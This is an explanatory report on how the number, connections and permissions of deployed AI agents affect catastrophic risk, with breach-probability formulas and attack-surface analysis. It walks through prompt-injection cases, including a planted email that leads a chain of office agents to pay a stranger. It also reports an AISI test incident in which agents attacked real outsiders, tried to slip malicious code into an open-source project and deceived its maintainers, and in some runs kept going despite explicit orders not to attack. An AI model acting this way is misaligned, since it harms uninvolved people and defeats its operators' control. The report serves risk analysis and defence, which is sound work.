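# How the number of deployed AI systems affects catastrophic risk

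## What is counted, and what containment means

Companies, governments and private people run artificial intelligence (AI) systems in large and growing numbers. Besides answering questions, many of these systems now browse the web, write and run code, send email and pass work to one another. Researchers in AI safety and computer security disagree about whether the number itself is dangerous. One argument is that each additional system makes a disaster more likely, because an attacker needs only one system whose limits fail. The opposing argument is that more systems might mean more defence, because AI systems can also find flaws, watch other systems and repair damage. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "the number of AI systems" and "failure" each have several meanings.

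A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to a whole society or to the world, and its estimated probability depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable intangible loss, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that the criteria are not equally severe. A worldwide computer outage might cost $100 billion and kill hardly anyone, while a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their threshold for deaths is also relatively low. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths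 have produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, far below estimates based on the looser definition.

### Four different numbers

A model is a trained AI program, stored as a file of numbers (its weights). Anyone who has the file can copy it and run many copies at once. Each running copy is an instance. An agent is an instance that can act through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it.

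The number of AI systems can mean the number of organisations that hold a powerful model's weights on machines they control. This number matters for theft and recklessness because each organisation has its own security and judgement. It can also mean the number of distinct models, which matters because copies of one model share its flaws, or the number of running instances, each of which is another occasion for something to go wrong. Or it can mean the number of connections between agents, through which one agent can send another a message or read a document it has written.

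Any of these numbers can change without the others changing. Suppose one company trains one model and runs it in a million conversations that are closed off from each other. There is one holder, one model, a million instances and no connections. If the company then publishes the weights and a thousand firms download them, the number of holders rises from one to 1,001, but there is still only one model, and the number of running instances need not increase.

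The AI Village is nearly the opposite of the million closed conversations. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows this project, run by the research initiative AI Digest, in which 27 agents built on models from several developers pursue common goals. Each agent has its own virtual computer, but they share a group chat, email and documents. Twenty-seven is a tiny number of instances, but if every agent can write to every other, they form 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs. In general, *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the agents roughly quadruples the possible connections. This formula gives a ceiling, and large networks will fall far below it because most agents have no reason to talk to most others.

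Such connections can spread errors as well as attacks. During a project on global poverty, the Village's agents built a tool to check whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent back a polite and probably automated refusal. The agents took the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and saved that to memory as something to mention in all later outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity used the tool to check more than 100 million possible recipients. A single agent could have made the first mistake, but Kozobarich sees a danger in groups because other agents can pick up an error, record it and base decisions on it. The Village is a field site without controls, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

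### Containment and its failures

The oldest picture of containment, the "AI box", is of a single, very capable AI on a sealed computer with no network. Its makers talk to it through a text screen. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested the apparent weak point, the person at the screen. He played the AI and a volunteer played the guard, and they exchanged only text. In each of the first two games, the guard agreed to open the box. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private, so outsiders have little to judge the games by. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later distinguished physical containment, which closes every route to the outside except a few chosen channels, from informational containment, which restricts what may pass through those channels.

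An agent needs some access to the outside world to book a train or repair a website, so operators today limit that access instead of blocking it completely. The agent often works on an isolated machine, commonly a virtual one, which is a computer simulated in software that the operator can wipe and restart. Its permissions are limited, so it might be able to read a calendar but not change it. Network limits restrict the addresses it can contact, sometimes to a short list. The AI Village combines several such measures, including a separate virtual computer for each agent and a rule against sending strangers unsolicited messages, but it does not shield the agents from one another.

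Containment, in this broader sense, means the limits on what an AI system can reach and change, whoever or whatever tries to get past them. A breach is a failure of containment in one system. It can be trivial, as when an agent moves a calendar entry that it should only have been able to read, and the result may be a missed lunch appointment. The catastrophe threshold is the number or kind of breaches it would take to cause a catastrophe.

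Each operator sets its own limits, so a model that one firm contains tightly may run at another with access to everything. The number of models is therefore a poor guide to how many sets of limits have to hold. A thousand systems under one firm's careful limits may also be less worrying than ten systems under limits that ten firms each improvised, although all thousand will share any mistake the one firm made.

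The limits have to hold against both outsiders who want to steal from the system, break it or use it, and AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI model broke containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An outsider has to find a way in, and a defender can inspect what arrives. But an AI system is already inside, so the defender has to watch how it uses the passwords and access its operator gave it for its work.

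An outsider can sometimes misdirect an agent without breaking into any system, by planting text that the agent reads and then obeys as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Suppose somebody asks an agent to summarise a web page about the history of lighthouses, and a line near the bottom tells any AI that reads it to finish with a recipe for lemon cake. The agent returns a decent summary followed by the recipe. This works because a language model takes in its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page as one stream of text. Training can teach the model to give these parts different weight, but nothing in the stream guarantees that it will. The recipe is harmless, but if an agent can send email or move money, the same confusion lets a stranger use the agent's permissions. The stranger might try this through any page, message or shared document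 the agent reads.

### How many there are in 2026

There appears to be no sound public count of the AI agents in use, only estimates of how many the world's hardware could run. The most careful recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because that memory is the bottleneck in making AI chips. They calculated how many top-end chips the memory would allow and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

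The hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion with a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats the larger figure as an upper bound. Because agents can work nights and weekends, 1.9 billion of them would work as many hours as about 8 billion full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. The larger figure is also close to a real case of the earlier thought experiment, because it counts instances of a single model without measuring how many of them can reach one another.

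These figures are estimates. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to use the chips, and slow construction of data centres could delay their installation. To estimate revenue, they assume that only a fifth of the computing power does paid work. At that share, 1.9 billion agents would become 380 million. They also count an agent as one session running without a break, whereas most people's agents work for a while and stop. The 27 agents of the AI Village run for eight hours a day, so they count as nine by Epoch's measure. The same hardware could therefore support many more part-time agents than the estimated number.

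The trend in deployment is clearer than its current level. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while computing capacity measured in the ordinary way had grown 2.6-fold. The two figures can differ because, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief*, a chip's performance at running models can improve much more than its raw speed. The estimate does not mean that 4.6 times as many agents are running, because operators can also use new capacity for bigger models or for longer work by the agents they already have.

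### Where experts rank the risk

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and may then revise their own. One of the 24 categories, "multi-agent risks", covers harm that arises when AI agents interact. Their incentives can lead them into conflict or collusion, and the way they are connected can cause cascading failures and new security vulnerabilities.

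The panel ranked multi-agent risks outside the five with the highest expected severity, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Multi-agent risks were also not among the five that participants most often chose when asked for their three greatest worries. In a scenario where governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Only five risks remained above 10%, and multi-agent risks were not among them, so the panel's estimate for multi-agent risks was between 5% and 10%.

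There are reasons not to rely on either the low rank or the high number. The five most severe risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so small differences in judgement could reorder them. Participants rated severity only in their own fields, and 109 of them claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who study a danger professionally tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The survey rounds ran from September to November 2025, before the growth in capacity and the Hugging Face breach of the following year.

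A bigger difficulty is that the category does not measure how more systems would affect overall risk. If a criminal uses ten thousand agents to attack power companies, the harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, while harm from planted text taking over an agent belongs under AI security vulnerabilities, a separate entry on the list. One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". On that view, the category would be expected to rank near the middle even if the number of systems mattered a great deal.

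Other participants disagreed about what large numbers of AI systems would lead to. One feared losing track of "millions of autonomous AI agents" that society depended on too heavily to switch off. Another also pictured many systems, each pursuing a narrow goal such as making a profit or running a power grid, but expected many smaller failures that would cause real economic and social damage, with less risk of the all-or-nothing outcome that a single superintelligent AI might bring.

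## The argument that one failure is enough

People who work in computer security often complain that a defender has to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. The same thought, applied to AI, gives an argument that large numbers of systems are dangerous in themselves. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every AI system has some chance of a breach in any given year.
2. Breaches are roughly independent, so a breach in one system makes a breach in another neither more nor less likely.
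3. Attackers can try often and can pick the weakest system.
4. One breach is enough for a catastrophe.
5. So as the number of systems grows, catastrophe becomes almost certain, unless each system becomes safer about as fast as the number rises.

### The formula

Write *p* for the chance that one system suffers a breach within a year, and *n* for the number of systems. One system gets through the year without a breach with probability 1 − *p*. If breaches are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all *n* systems get through with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance *P* of at least one breach somewhere is the remainder:

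*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1% a year, or one breach in a thousand years of running, then *P* is 1% for 10 systems, 9.5% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and nearly 100% for 10,000. While *P* is small, it is close to *n* × *p*, so doubling the number of systems about doubles the risk. As *P* gets larger, it grows more slowly, because a year with several breaches counts only once.

A regulator might instead ask how safe each system has to be. To keep *P* at 1% with 1,000 systems, *p* must be about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than in the example. This would be very hard to confirm by observation, because it would take about 300,000 system-years without a breach to show with 95% confidence that *p* was that low. With 1,000 systems, that would take 300 years.

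The result also depends heavily on the systems failing independently, which copies of one model may not do. If all 1,000 systems failed together or not at all, *P* would be 0.1% instead of 63%, but any failure would involve all 1,000 systems.

The same formula appears in earlier work on a different danger. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) considers a number of people, groups or states that each control a means of ending civilisation and have the same yearly chance of using it, whether from malice or by mistake. In the notation above, civilisation survives *y* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*ny*). Risk therefore builds up over years just as it does over systems, so 100 systems running for ten years carry the same risk as 1,000 running for one. The paper also derives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*n* × *p*) years. For 1,000 AI systems, each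 with a 0.1% yearly chance of a breach, that would be roughly eight months if one breach were enough to end civilisation.

Sotos assumed that the actors are independent, the weapon never fails, and the first use is the last. Actors count only if they can both obtain the weapon and deliver it, so Sotos put the number for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are fairly well known. For biotechnology the count could be as high as 180,000, the number of scientists with five or more papers on genetic techniques. Machine intelligences could add to the count if they had the means, and good defences would reduce it. For AI, the formula's *n* should likewise include only the systems whose breach could plausibly lead to catastrophe, which would exclude most customer-service chatbots.

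Real systems also differ in how easily they fail. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts an actor that is six times as risky as the rest as six actors, which works well when the chances of failure are small. But an average can conceal large differences between systems. If 999 systems out of 1,000 are perfectly secure and the last is certain to fail, the average chance of failure is still 0.1% and *P* is 100%.

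### Small chances that tests miss

Every useful AI system almost certainly has some chance of a breach. The dispute is about how large that chance is, and ordinary testing is bad at measuring small chances. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-run test without a failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studied this problem within single models. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but people may send it billions a day once it is in use. For each query, the researchers estimated an "elicitation probability", the share of answers that would show the unwanted behaviour if the model answered the query many times. Many queries that a model almost always refuses have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. Over *n* queries, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1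 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which is the formula above with a separate probability for each query.

Much of that risk comes from the few worst queries. Jones and colleagues found that the worst queries in a sample become more dangerous at a regular rate as the sample grows, so a small test can help forecast the risk of a far larger deployment. Their queries asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That is a wide margin, but a test that only counted failures might well have found none. Their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's refusals, and attackers who do adapt could succeed more often than forecast.

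### More systems or more attempts

The formula assumes that every system faces its own attacks, but attackers have limited time and money, and adding a system does not add an attacker. Suppose that all the world's attackers can make a total of 1,000 attempts a year and that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. They have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, whether they spread the attempts over ten systems or ten thousand. On this view, the risk depends on the number of attempts and hardly at all on the number of systems.

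More systems would still help attackers, because they would have more targets to choose from. If one system in a thousand has a glaring mistake in its set-up, a world with ten systems has a 1% chance of containing such a system, and a world with 10,000 almost certainly contains several. An attacker who can find one can exploit it however well the others are set up, and its operator may have little reason to fix it if other people would suffer the harm. Attackers can also use AI agents to make more attempts.

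The formula fits better when the danger comes from the AI system itself. A system can act against its operator's wishes without an outsider targeting it, so the opportunities for this kind of failure increase with *n*.

### Attacks that take many steps

A disaster usually requires several steps to succeed. An attacker might have to get in, gain wider permissions, reach something valuable, stay unnoticed and then do the damage. An AI system trying to escape a well-built sandbox would have to get past every barrier, and a single working alarm would be enough to catch it. The probabilities of success at each step multiply, which favours the defenders. Five steps that each succeed half the time would all succeed only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

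This objection is stronger than it appears, because extra layers compound. Three more independent layers, each stopping nine attempts in ten, would divide the attacker's chance of success by a thousand, which would offset a thousandfold increase in the number of systems. If such layers were cheap and independent, operators could offset almost any growth in the number of systems.

Repeated attempts undo much of the advantage. At 3% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, whether they target one system or a hundred. But the attempts are independent only if defenders learn nothing from the failures. A failed attack can alert the operator, who can then fix the vulnerability and warn everyone else. An AI system that tries to escape and fails may not get another chance, because its operators can switch it off. The 96% figure therefore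 applies mainly when nobody notices the failed attempts.

A capable adversary can also aim at the weak point of every layer, and the skills that get it past one layer will probably help it pass the rest. Suppose that one attacker in ten is highly skilled and gets past any given layer 95% of the time, while the others do so 45% of the time. A randomly chosen attacker then has a 9% chance of passing all five layers, instead of the 3% chance it would have if the layers failed independently. The skilled attackers pass all five 77% of the time and account for about four-fifths of the successes. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the higher risk, because each layer would still stop half of all attackers.

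The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well AI agents carry out long attacks using "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an agent must complete many steps to reach protected data. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. If an attack had five equally hard steps, a 60% overall success rate would mean passing each step about 90% of the time. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Twenty attempts on simulated networks give only a rough idea of how these models would perform elsewhere, but assuming that they succeed at each step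 half the time may already underestimate them.

### Worlds in which one actor suffices

The argument works only if a single successful breach is enough to cause a catastrophe, because a breach can be certain to happen without being disastrous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines when one might be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

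Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom regards this as luck, because nobody knew before the physics was worked out that a bomb would be hard to make.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that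 a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This is a far higher threshold than the million deaths that Saeri and colleagues used in their survey. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

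Two of Bostrom's cases differ mainly in whether one success is enough. In both, five semi-skilled people work for a year to build a weapon. In one case they build a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. In the other they make a biological agent, and a single release kills billions. The work is equally hard and the same number of teams might attempt it, but only the biological case fits the one-failure argument. In a third case, people can make bombs at the kitchen table. No individual could easily destroy civilisation with them, but he expects that hundreds of individuals would each destroy a city, so that world is vulnerable even though it takes hundreds of attacks to ruin it.

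He also describes a world with much worse global warming, in which no single actor can do much harm. A great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined harm is devastating. The number of actors matters a great deal here, but it would be a mistake to look for a single fatal failure.

A sceptical reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, planes, computer hacking or any of the other usual examples. It also warns that extreme cases tend to lead to bad policy. The missing trend is a good reason to doubt that the world is already gradually becoming vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's claim, because one sufficiently bad invention would be enough and might appear without a visible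 trend leading up to it.

For AI, the premise is plausible only for particular breaches. One might be losing control of a system that can guide a novice through every step of making a pandemic weapon. Theft of such a model's weights would also be hard to contain, because nobody can recover every copy of a file.

### How many breaches make a catastrophe

The formula can be extended to other catastrophe thresholds. If it takes *k* breaches to cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is the chance of *k* or more breaches. That is one minus the combined chance of exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* − 1 breaches. If breaches are independent, the chance of exactly *i* breaches is C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* systems out of *n*. The table keeps *p* at 0.1% a year.

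| Systems | Expected breaches a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | about 7 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | nearly 100% | 97% |

With 1,000 systems, raising the threshold from one breach to five cuts the risk from 63% to 0.4%. The risk still depends on the number of systems, and at first that dependence is steeper. Going from 1,000 systems to 2,000 raises the chance of at least one breach from 63% to 86%, while the chance of five or more rises from 0.4% to about 5%. If a catastrophe requires several breaches, the world can look safe for a long time and then become unsafe after fairly modest growth in the number of systems.

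The threshold for ordinary agents seems to be high. Li and Bye's estimate of how many agents the world's hardware could run started in the tens of millions. If ten million agents were running and *p* were 0.1%, there would be 10,000 breaches a year. Ordinary agents may be much more secure than that, but it seems more likely that a typical breach is far from enough to cause a catastrophe. This is weak evidence about future agents, which may be able to do more once something has gone wrong.

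The threshold depends partly on the system's capability. An attacker gains little from breaching a model that offers nothing beyond what a search engine would. But if the model can plan and carry out an attack that the attacker could not have managed alone, far fewer breaches may be needed.

The risk also depends on the resources each agent can reach, which its operator controls. Saeri and colleagues counted a $100 billion loss as catastrophic. Reaching that total would take 100,000 breaches at a million dollars each, or five at $20 billion each. At a 0.1% annual breach rate, 100 million agents would be expected to produce 100,000 breaches every year. With that many breaches, luck hardly affects the outcome, and the yearly loss exceeds $100 billion if the average breach costs more than a million dollars.

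The risk also depends on how quickly operators detect and repair breaches. Suppose two breaches are dangerous only if both are open at the same time, as when one gives access to a system and the other disables its backup. If each of 1,000 systems has a 0.1% chance of being breached in a year, the chance of two or more breaches that year is 26%. If operators find and repair each breach within a week, the chance that two overlap is about 2%, and if they need a day, it is about 0.3%. Fast repair helps much less when a breach does its damage in the first hour or the damage is permanent.

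### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI had its own incident while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, some of them directed at real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer rejected the code.

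The agents did not escape their isolated machines or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The agents went beyond the task's intended scope, but no technical barrier enforced that scope, so there was little containment to breach.

AISI gives several reasons for what happened. The task was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These reasons do not explain everything, since in some runs agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

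The misconduct went on between 25 and 28 July. On the 28th, general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but detection had been slow because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. A few actions had limited effects outside, but the institute found no resulting harm, and AISI (2026) reported the same in October after further investigation. It attributes much of this to human caution and admits that several cases came close to causing harm. With a less careful maintainer, the malicious code might have reached the project's users.

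Observers disagreed about how surprising this was. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought attacks on real targets were to be expected once the institute had combined open internet access with disabled filters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried because several developers' models had recently taken routes that nobody authorised, even though the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this. The two views are compatible, since the set-up made the behaviour likely and the developers' training did not reliably stop it.

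The overall rate of unsanctioned actions, ten runs out of 122 or 8%, is an average over very different models. Putting 8% into the formula would make another case almost certain in a hundred runs, but it would wrongly treat every run as equally risky. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. For GPT-5.6 Sol it was one in 35, or 3%. The other five models had none in 44 runs between them, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The runs were also not fully independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind.

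AISI later tested how general the behaviour was. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting after several failed attempts at the task. Mythos 5 attempted to attack an uninvolved outsider 60% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7%. The other four models did so 1% of the time or less, and two of them never did.

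So *p* can differ several hundredfold between models given the same task. *p* also depends on how easy the attack is. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, which suggests that it would have gone further in a more permissive environment. The rates for Anthropic's newer models may be low partly because these models more often suspect that they are taking a safety test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

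Clear instructions reduce the chance of an attack but do not eliminate it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and added statements to Mythos 5's notes that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. The model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added an explicit order not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs is 72%.

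Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) yields a very different rate. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, including hacking tests, many other evaluations and training runs, for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It found four, or one in 120 million, all from hacking tests that a single partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. An earlier search, limited to about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests where internet access seemed possible, had found three of the four, or one in 47,000. The same three incidents look thousands of times rarer when the denominator includes hundreds of millions of transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to gain such access. Neither rate is strictly comparable with AISI's, because Anthropic counted a narrower and more serious kind of event.

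A rate per run therefore applies to one combination of model, task, access and supervision. AISI's figures show that an AI agent can carry out sustained deception of real people without being asked to, and that this need not be rare under permissive conditions. To estimate *p* for ordinary deployment, we would need to know how often deployed agents face a hard task with open access and weak monitoring, and how often they then go beyond their instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside its tests.

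## How each added system enlarges the attack surface

An agent that reads strangers' email and pays bills offers an attacker far more than one that summarises articles about lighthouses, but a simple count of systems treats the two as equally likely to be breached. Computer security measures this difference by attack surface, which is all the points through which an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it.

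### Measuring the ways in and out

*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) divides the surface into methods, channels and data items. Methods are the pieces of a program that take in data from outside (entry points) or send data out (exit points). Channels are the connections through which an outsider reaches the program. Data items are stored data, such as files and database records, which an attacker can write to and the system may read later. For an AI agent, these might be the function that fetches new mail, the connection to the mail server and a folder of shared documents.

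Each of these resources has a weight, which is the damage an attacker could do through it (*d*) divided by the effort of using it (*e*). A method that runs with an administrator's rights weighs more than one that runs with an ordinary user's. The attack surface is then three totals:

*surface* = (Σ *d*/*e* over methods, Σ *d*/*e* over channels, Σ *d*/*e* over data items)

A large attack surface means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and do more damage, not that the code has many flaws. Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, a summary of the framework, reports a formal result that a larger surface allows the same attacker more potential attacks. The result does not establish how many of them would succeed.

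An earlier, informal way of measuring attack surface gives some reason to trust the idea. Michael Howard of Microsoft and two colleagues listed twenty Windows features that attackers often used, weighted them by judgement and scored seven versions of Windows. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack surface, which was consistent with the versions' relative susceptibility to worms such as Code Red and Nimda. Manadhata and Wing use their metric only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one program. An office could reasonably compare its own set-up before and after adding an AI agent, but a total for all the world's AI agents would make little sense.

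Their model also defines a system's attack surface relative to its surroundings, which include other systems. A program that accepts data from another program has an entry point there. A new agent can therefore enlarge the attack surface of agents already running, even if nobody changes them. This is easy to overlook with language models, because prompt injection makes any text that reaches an agent a possible entry point.

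### Three ways to add an eleventh agent

Suppose an office has ten agents that read email from strangers. Each could do 2 units of damage and takes 1 unit of effort to mislead by email. Each contributes 2 to the attack surface, for a total of 20. The office then adds an eleventh agent.

| The eleventh agent | What it adds | New total |
|---|---|---|
| An identical copy, isolated from the others | 2 for its inbox | 22 |
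| A copy with a payment tool, which raises the possible damage to 20 | 20 for its inbox | 40 |
| A copy that can message all the others | 2 for its inbox and 1 for each of ten new channels | 32 |

Each channel in the last row leads to an agent that can do 2 units of damage, but an attacker has to take over the eleventh agent first. That doubles the effort, so each channel's weight is 1. The numbers are invented, and the table combines methods and channels for simplicity. The number of agents rises by 10% in every row, while the attack surface grows by 10%, 100% or 60%.

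The isolated copy might add even less. If it works on the same mailbox as an existing agent, it gives an attacker another way to do damage that was already possible. An outsider has almost no way to attack it if it never receives text from outside.

### Systems, connections and delegated trust

The attack surface can grow with the number of systems, the number of connections between them, or the amount of trust delegated. Doubling the number of isolated agents with the same rights roughly doubles the attack surface.

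The attack surface can grow much faster through connections between agents. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 10 agents have 45 and 100 agents have 4,950, which is 110 times as many. The design determines how many of these exist. If all communication goes through one of the 100 agents, they need only 99 connections. A shared document that all 100 can read and edit also needs few connections, but anything one agent writes there can reach the other 99.

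Delegated trust can enlarge the attack surface without adding a new agent. This happens when an agent with few rights can get one with many rights to act for it. Suppose only one agent in ten can make payments, and it takes orders only from a human manager. An attacker who wants money has to mislead that agent. If the manager then lets it accept requests from the other nine, misleading any of the ten might be enough. Computer scientists call the agent with the rights a "confused deputy", because it uses its authority for someone who should not have that authority.

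Requests can also pass through intermediaries. If ten agents all trust one another, a request can travel from one particular agent to another by 109,601 different routes without visiting any agent twice. No operator could examine them all, but none would need to, because every route to the money ends at the payments agent, where one reliable check would cover all of them.

### An office with three agents

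A firm might have an email agent, a calendar agent and a payments agent. The email agent reads messages from anyone and can add events to the firm's calendar. The calendar agent books venues and asks the payments agent to pay the deposits. The payments agent can send up to $5,000 at a time, accepts requests only from the calendar agent, and never reads anything from outside the firm.

The email agent and the payments agent each look reasonably safe on their own, because strangers can reach only the email agent and only the payments agent can spend money.

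Suppose a stranger's message misleads the email agent into recording a conference dinner that does not exist, with a deposit due on Friday. The calendar agent finds the dinner in the firm's calendar and requests the deposit. The payments agent confirms that the request came from the calendar agent and pays. Nobody broke into the payments agent, and it correctly followed its rule about whom to obey. The rule did not protect the firm because a stranger had, in effect, written the calendar entry.

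The firm has only three agents and uses two of the three possible connections between them. In the metric's terms, the damage an attacker can do through the email agent's inbox has risen to $5,000 a time. Fifty more agents that summarise public reports and have no link to these three might well add less risk than the single permission to request deposits.

Adding agents can even shrink the attack surface. If one agent did all three jobs, a misleading email could lead directly to a payment. Dividing the work helps when the agent at each handover actually checks what it receives, for instance by comparing the deposit with a signed contract, but it helps much less if each agent trusts the one before.

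### How often single agents fall for planted text

Much of the public evidence on prompt injection comes from contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company that pays people to attack AI models in simulated settings. Its largest contest yet offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios until 2 November 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan had already been holding such contests regularly since late 2025, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

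The most detailed results come from an early round. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. To win, the attacker generally had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final reply to the user. Requiring concealment is realistic because most users read the reply, not the long record of what the agent did.

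*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on 22 models succeeded. In a later, smaller contest, the success rate was similar, at about 3%, and ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 138 of them for an even chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5, and about eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

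Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against agents that used tools such as shopping or banking services as against agents that wrote code. General ability was a poor predictor of security, since a model's score on a hard science test correlated only weakly with its vulnerability, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

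The attackers could see the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, so these rates do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call them an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Attackers who can adapt over several turns might do better.

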